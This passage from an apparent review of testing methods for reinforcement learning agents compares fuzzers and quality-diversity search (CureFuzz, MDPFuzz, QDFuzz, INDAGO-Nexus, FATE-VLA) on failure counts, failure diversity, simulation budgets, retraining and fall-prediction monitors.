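| Behaviour, two clusters | 1 | 2 |
| Behaviour, three clusters | 2 | 2 |
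| Behaviour, four clusters | 3 | 2 |

With two behaviour clusters, every crash between 20 and 28 metres counts as the same kind of failure, so B wins. With four, the crashes at 20 and 23 metres count as different kinds, so A wins.

Published results can shift just as much with the choice of grid. He and colleagues divided each dimension of the state space into 5, 10 or 100 sections and counted the grid cells that contained a failure. For the CARLA agent trained with reinforcement learning, CureFuzz's failures occupied 10.0, 30.2 and 89.4 cells, and MDPFuzz's occupied 9.0, 17.8 and 29.8. CureFuzz therefore found 11% more kinds of failure than MDPFuzz with 5 sections, but three times as many with 100. In Coop Navi, even five sections put almost every failure from these two fuzzers in its own cell, so each fuzzer had nearly as many kinds of failure as failures.

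### Choosing the number of clusters

A common way to choose $k$ is the silhouette score. If $a$ is a failure's average distance to the others in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average score is close to 1 when the clusters are compact and far apart. Bartlett and colleagues add a cluster only if it raises the average by at least 20%, so that noise doesn't split a cluster in two. This rule strongly favours having few clusters. The score can't exceed 1, so if two clusters average above 0.83, the rule can't select a larger number, even if each cluster contains several kinds of failure.

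Xu and colleagues avoid choosing a single $k$ by reporting results for every $k$ from 2 to 40, with the same clusters for all methods. On DonkeyCar, when all the predictors ranked random configurations, several older ones covered more clusters than DreamTest at small $k$, but DreamTest led at larger $k$, so reporting only one value would have determined which predictor came first.

Even with a range of $k$, researchers still have to decide what to record. For Humanoid, Xu and colleagues record only the torso's height, so a forward fall and a backward fall look alike if the torso drops at the same rate.

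Failure counts can shrink a lot under stricter definitions. Of the 36.8 failures from DreamTest's genetic search on DonkeyCar, only 3.8 were new, and those covered 1.1 clusters. The 12.2 new failures from ranking covered 4.8 clusters.

### An archive of behaviours

Quality-diversity search looks for solutions that are varied as well as good. Its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution found in each (*Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search*, 2024). Roboticists use it to find many different policies that all work well.

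*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* keeps the policy fixed and searches for starting configurations instead:

1. Choose two numbers that describe an episode, and lay a grid of 50 by 50 cells over their ranges. For Lunar Lander, these are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical velocity when it first touches the ground.
2. Run 1,000 random configurations and put each one in the cell that matches the agent's behaviour.
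3. Pick tests from the archive, alter them slightly and run the agent on the results.
4. If a new test's cell is empty, store the test. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever test has the lower return.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then pick out the tests that failed.

A test that ends in a successful landing with a high return can stay in the archive if no other test has produced that behaviour. Varying that test may lead to a kind of failure that a search only for low returns would miss.

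The experiments also included Novelty Search, which looks for unfamiliar behaviour and ignores the return. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. The table compares the number of failures each method found with the number found by random testing.

| Method | BipedalWalker | Lunar Lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | up to +206% | up to +12% |
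| Novelty Search | +56% | up to +152% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | about equal | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in all three tasks. The evidence that its failures were more varied is weaker. In Lunar Lander, its failures occupied 189% more cells than those from random testing, but it also found about three times as many failures. In the other two tasks, the number of cells with failures did not differ significantly from random testing.

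By another measure, the failures in Lunar Lander were less varied than those from random testing, with final states up to 30% closer together. The suggested explanation is that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then crashed on the same edge of the landscape. Whether these failures are varied depends on which moment of the episode the tester looks at.

The results also depend on which two numbers define the grid. Across four pairs tested on BipedalWalker, MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing, while Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more. A tester who doesn't know which aspects of behaviour are important can't tell in advance which pair will work. He et al. left a similar tool out of their comparison because they lacked the expertise to design such features for their tasks.

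*Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a journal article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, develops the approach. Kang and colleagues call the method QDFuzz.

### INDAGO-Nexus: likely failures that differ

INDAGO searches for configurations that a trained classifier considers dangerous, and it can return nearly the same one many times. In October 2025 Bartlett and colleagues added a second objective. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, also maximises the distance between a new test and those it has already selected:

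1. Start with a population of 50 configurations that made the agent fail during training.
2. Score each one by its predicted probability of failure and its distance from the selected tests.
3. Combine and alter the better configurations, changing the inputs that most affect the prediction, and keep the best of the old and new ones.
4. Stop after 50 generations, or earlier if the trade-off between the two scores stops improving.
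5. Add one configuration to the selected tests and start again.

The simulator runs only the selected tests. Step 5 requires a choice because the best configurations trade off failure probability against distance from the selected tests. Suppose three configurations have failure probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, and distances of 1, 8 and 10. The tool can choose the first, which is the most likely to fail, or the "knee point", where improving one score further would greatly worsen the other. Here the knee point is the second configuration.

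The table gives medians over 50 runs. Bartlett and colleagues counted kinds of failure by clustering the traces.

| | INDAGO-Nexus | INDAGO |
|---|---|---|
| Parking: failures | 10 | 14.5 |
| Parking: kinds of failure | 7 | 5 |
| Humanoid: failures | 1 | 2 |
| Humanoid: kinds of failure | 1 | 1 |
| DonkeyCar: kinds of failure | 5.5 | 3 |

In Parking, INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures but more kinds of failure. In DonkeyCar, the median was 5.5 with an interquartile range of 6, so a single run may show little benefit. Choosing the knee point helped in Parking, where choosing the most likely failure gave only three or four kinds of failure. In DonkeyCar, choosing the most likely failure worked at least as well as choosing the knee point.

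The comparison also used INDAGO's genetic algorithm, because it had found the most failures in the original study. Biagiola and Tonella had recommended hill climbing because it found more varied failures, so INDAGO-Nexus still has to be compared with that stronger baseline for variety.

Bartlett and colleagues also report that INDAGO-Nexus reached its first failure up to 67% sooner. But INDAGO's time in Parking had a median of 150.53 and an interquartile range of just 0.03. The time to a first failure should depend on luck and vary much more than that, so a fixed time limit probably determined INDAGO's median.

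### Novelty, early stopping and generated tests

CureFuzz measures novelty by how badly one small network predicts another's output, as the previous section described. It then gives each stored test an "energy", which determines how often the fuzzer selects it:

$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma d.$$

Here $r$ is the return, $i$ is the novelty, and $d$ is the distance between the episode's final state and the final state after a small change to the start. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms. When the return is positive, the first term is below 1 and the second is at least 1, so novelty counts for more than a low return.

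SeqDivFuzz tries to save time by stopping repetitive episodes early. While an episode runs, a neural network compares its states with stored reference sequences, and the fuzzer ends the episode if they are too similar. This can help if an episode takes a minute and the comparison takes a second. However, an episode that begins like an earlier one may still end in a new failure, which the fuzzer would miss.

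A method that Kang and colleagues call G-Model generates tests with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. It trains the model on normal episodes, then adjusts it to produce tests that end in unfamiliar states. As He and colleagues point out, this ignores everything before the final state. In Coop Navi, they found 185 failures with G-Model and 85 with CureFuzz, but most of G-Model's failures were near the edges of the area where agents could start.

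### Six methods on the same agents

In July 2026 Kang and colleagues published the broadest comparison of these methods. They gave random testing and five fuzzers 12 hours each on Mountain Car, BipedalWalker and CARLA, and ran each combination five times on the same hardware. They counted a failure only if a second policy passed the same test. The table shows average results for the two harder tasks.

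| Method | BipedalWalker: failures | Share of tests | Behaviour clusters | CARLA: failures | Share of tests | Behaviour clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8,026 | 1.81% | 15.8 | 157 | 6.6% | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 3.32% | 13.0 | 291 | 15.2% | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 5.56% | 16.4 | 195 | 9.0% | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 1.04% | 2.0 | 188 | 7.9% | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 1.14% | 2.0 | 140 | 6.3% | 7.4 |
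| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 1.32% | 2.0 | 77 | 3.8% | 8.4 |

In Mountain Car, MDPFuzz found 5,861 failures, random testing 5,731 and QDFuzz 5,455, while the other methods found between 1,045 and 1,210. Guidance gave almost no advantage over random testing because there was only one number to vary.

MDPFuzz's win is not evidence for coverage guidance. After Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication, Kang and colleagues adopted a version that probably leaves out the density. They never state this outright, but they describe its guidance as driven by sensitivity.

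MDPFuzz clearly outperforms random testing in BipedalWalker, but its advantage in CARLA is uncertain. The CARLA results varied so much between runs that the advantage is less than two standard errors. Kang and colleagues report that the advantage is statistically significant, but their test can't reach significance at the 5% level with only five pairs of runs, so they must have combined results across environments.

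#### Counts that depend on the starting tests

CureFuzz found 1,000 failures in BipedalWalker from 1,000 starting tests, and it apparently discards a starting test once that test has led to a failure. The number of starting tests does not always limit the number of failures, since CureFuzz found 140 failures from 100 starting tests in CARLA.

In the retraining experiments, CureFuzz found 804 failures before any repair and between 785 and 804 after each of the six repairs. Random testing found between 3,629 and 6,502 on the same repaired agents. CureFuzz's count therefore seems to depend mostly on its supply of starting tests, and it provides very little evidence of whether a repair worked.

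#### Variety

No method found the most varied failures in every environment. In BipedalWalker, random testing covered about as many behaviour clusters as QDFuzz, a method designed for variety. In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most failures but covered the fewest clusters.

Many of the scores are exactly 2.0 in all five runs. Kang and colleagues used the 20% rule, and two is the smallest number of clusters that a silhouette score can evaluate, so these results may reflect the rule more than the failures.

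Varied inputs did not always lead to varied behaviour. SeqDivFuzz's failures in BipedalWalker came from eight clusters of terrain, compared with two for every other method, but they fell into only two behaviour clusters. According to the paper's text, SeqDivFuzz produced the most varied behaviour in this task, but the paper's table lists the eight clusters under inputs.

Kang and colleagues looked at two failures from each of two behaviour clusters. In one cluster, the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards, while in the other it lost its balance and fell backwards. The clusters can therefore separate different problems, though four examples are too few to show how often they do.

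The methods also rarely found failures from the same starting states, which Kang and colleagues take as a reason to combine them. Combining them is sensible, but this evidence for it is weak, because two methods can find the same weakness without trying exactly the same starting state.

### How the budget decides the winner

MDPFuzz found 63% more failures than QDFuzz in BipedalWalker because it ran 359,000 tests, while QDFuzz ran 132,000. QDFuzz found many more failures per test. At each method's rate, 5,000 tests would produce 278 failures with QDFuzz, 166 with MDPFuzz and 90 with random testing.

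The effect of simulator speed is easy to estimate. If a share $p$ of a method's tests fail, each episode takes $t$ seconds to simulate and choosing a test takes $o$ seconds, the method finds

$$\frac{3{,}600\,p}{t+o}$$

failures an hour. Random testing took 0.097 seconds per test. If its own choices took no time, MDPFuzz spent about 0.02 seconds choosing each test and QDFuzz about 0.23. The table shows what would happen in slower simulators if the share of failing tests stayed the same.

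| Simulation time per episode | Random | MDPFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.097 seconds (measured) | 669 an hour | 995 an hour | 611 an hour |
| 1 second | 65 an hour | 117 an hour | 163 an hour |
| 18 seconds | 3.6 an hour | 6.6 an hour | 11 an hour |

On a slower version of BipedalWalker, QDFuzz should overtake MDPFuzz once an episode takes about 0.3 seconds, but this prediction doesn't extend to other tasks. In CARLA, where choosing a test takes a tiny fraction of the total time, MDPFuzz also had the higher share of failing tests, although both results were very unstable.

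The length of the run can also affect how the methods rank. Kang and colleagues measured how early each method found its failures by plotting the running total against time in hours and taking the area under the curve. In BipedalWalker, the area was about 54,000 for QDFuzz and 48,000 for random testing, even though random testing finished with more failures. QDFuzz must have been ahead at some point and then fallen behind, so a shorter experiment could have ranked it above random testing.

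Another of their measures, the average number of alterations per failure, probably counts the successive changes between a starting test and the failing test it led to, so it can't be used to infer how many tests the fuzzer ran. For MDPFuzz in Mountain Car, the average was about one, even though only 1.3% of its tests failed.

Random testing does well in a fast simulator because it can run enough tests to find failures even when nearly all the tests pass. With only 50 tests and a failure rate of 1%, it has a 61% chance of finding nothing. Xu and colleagues ran 50 tests in Parking and found an average of 0.5 new failures with random testing. MDPFuzz did no better, finding 0.5 with the density and 0.7 without it, because a fuzzer learns from its own tests and 50 are too few to learn much. INDAGO-Nexus found 5.7 and DreamTest 14.5, but both also learned from the agent's training log.

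A search limited to 50 simulator runs can still spend a lot of time on other work. In Xu and colleagues' experiments on DonkeyCar, a complete hill-climbing search took 30 to 40 hours because it kept producing invalid roads. Ranking took about half an hour and found more new failures.

### Using the failures

#### Retraining

The section on boundary states compared how many failures each method found before and after Kang and colleagues retrained the BipedalWalker agent. They retrained it on 10,000 steps from failures and 90,000 normal steps. Each failure step was ten times as likely to be selected as a normal step, so slightly more than half of the training examples came from failures.

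The 1,000 reserved configurations give a better idea of what the repairs did. The original agent failed on 16 of them.

| Source of the failures | Original failures fixed | New failures | Total after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| G-Model | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| QDFuzz | 12 | 15 | 19 |

Every repair fixed most of the original failures but introduced enough new ones to cancel out most or all of the gain. Retraining seems to have shifted the agent's weaknesses more than it reduced them. Kang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment in CARLA, where they estimated training would take over a month.

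He and colleagues had a better result with ACAS Xu, for which they worked out by hand what the aircraft should have done in each failure. After they retrained the agent, CureFuzz found 73% fewer failures. They tested the repair only with CureFuzz, which had also supplied the original failures, so the improvement may not extend to failures that other fuzzers would find.

#### Monitoring

Kang and colleagues also used the failures to train a monitor that predicts whether the BipedalWalker agent is about to fall. They trained it on the last 25 steps before each fall and on 25-step stretches of successful episodes. When they trained it on failures found by one method and tested it on failures found by another, its accuracy was between 93% and 100%.

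These figures are less impressive than they look, because only 30% of the examples were failures and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 70% accurate. The monitor trained on failures found by random testing was 93.2% accurate on those found by CureFuzz, with a false-alarm rate of 0.24%. Nearly all its errors were therefore missed falls, and it missed about 22% of all falls.

A 300-step episode contains twelve stretches of 25 steps, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.24% per stretch, the monitor would raise a false alarm in about 2.8% of safe episodes if the errors were independent. The original agent fell in 1.6% of episodes, so most alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every fall.

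The monitor may also warn too late to help. The last 25 steps of an episode cover half a second, and by then the robot may already be falling. A useful test would measure how early the monitor can detect a fall that the robot could still prevent.

### Larger policies

The agents in Kang and colleagues' comparison are small, with about 134,000 weights in Mountain Car, 690,000 in BipedalWalker and 1.5 million in CARLA. Vision-language-action models, which control robots based on camera images and written instructions, are thousands of times larger, and OpenVLA has about seven billion weights. These models learn mostly by imitating demonstrations, but a tester can search for their failures in the same way.

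Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, tested OpenVLA and three other such models in a simulator. The robot had to pick up one of seven objects, such as a carrot or a sponge, and the search varied the object, its position and its orientation. The tool has no training log to learn from, so it begins with scenes that are far from those already tested. Once it has seen both a success and a failure, it trains a random forest to predict failures, and retrains it after every test. One version of the tool scores each candidate scene by

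$$\text{score} = \alpha\,p_{fail} + (1-\alpha)\,d,$$

where $p_{fail}$ is the predicted probability of failure and $d$ the distance to the nearest tested scene, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the budget used so far, up to a maximum of 0.85.

Suppose one scene has $p_{fail} = 0.9$ and $d = 0.2$, and another has $p_{fail} = 0.3$ and $d = 0.8$. After the tool has used a fifth of its budget, the scenes score 0.34 and 0.70, so it runs the second, which is less familiar. After four fifths, they score 0.76 and 0.40, so it runs the first, which is more likely to produce a failure.

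With this approach, the success rate of Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 fell from 64.4% to 34.7%. The tool chose scenes where it predicted failure, so the lower figure doesn't estimate how the robot would do in normal use. Even without targeted search, the model failed in more than a third of scenes, which gave the forest many failures to learn from. It would have far fewer with a policy that failed once in a thousand scenes.

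Kanwal and colleagues also report more varied failures, measured partly by the share of positions on the desk that the object passes through during failed runs. Additional failures can raise this share but can't lower it, so part of the gain in variety may come from finding more failures.

Network size does not directly limit this kind of search, because the tool only changes the scene and observes the result. A larger network does make each test slower, so fewer tests fit in the same time and choosing them carefully matters more.
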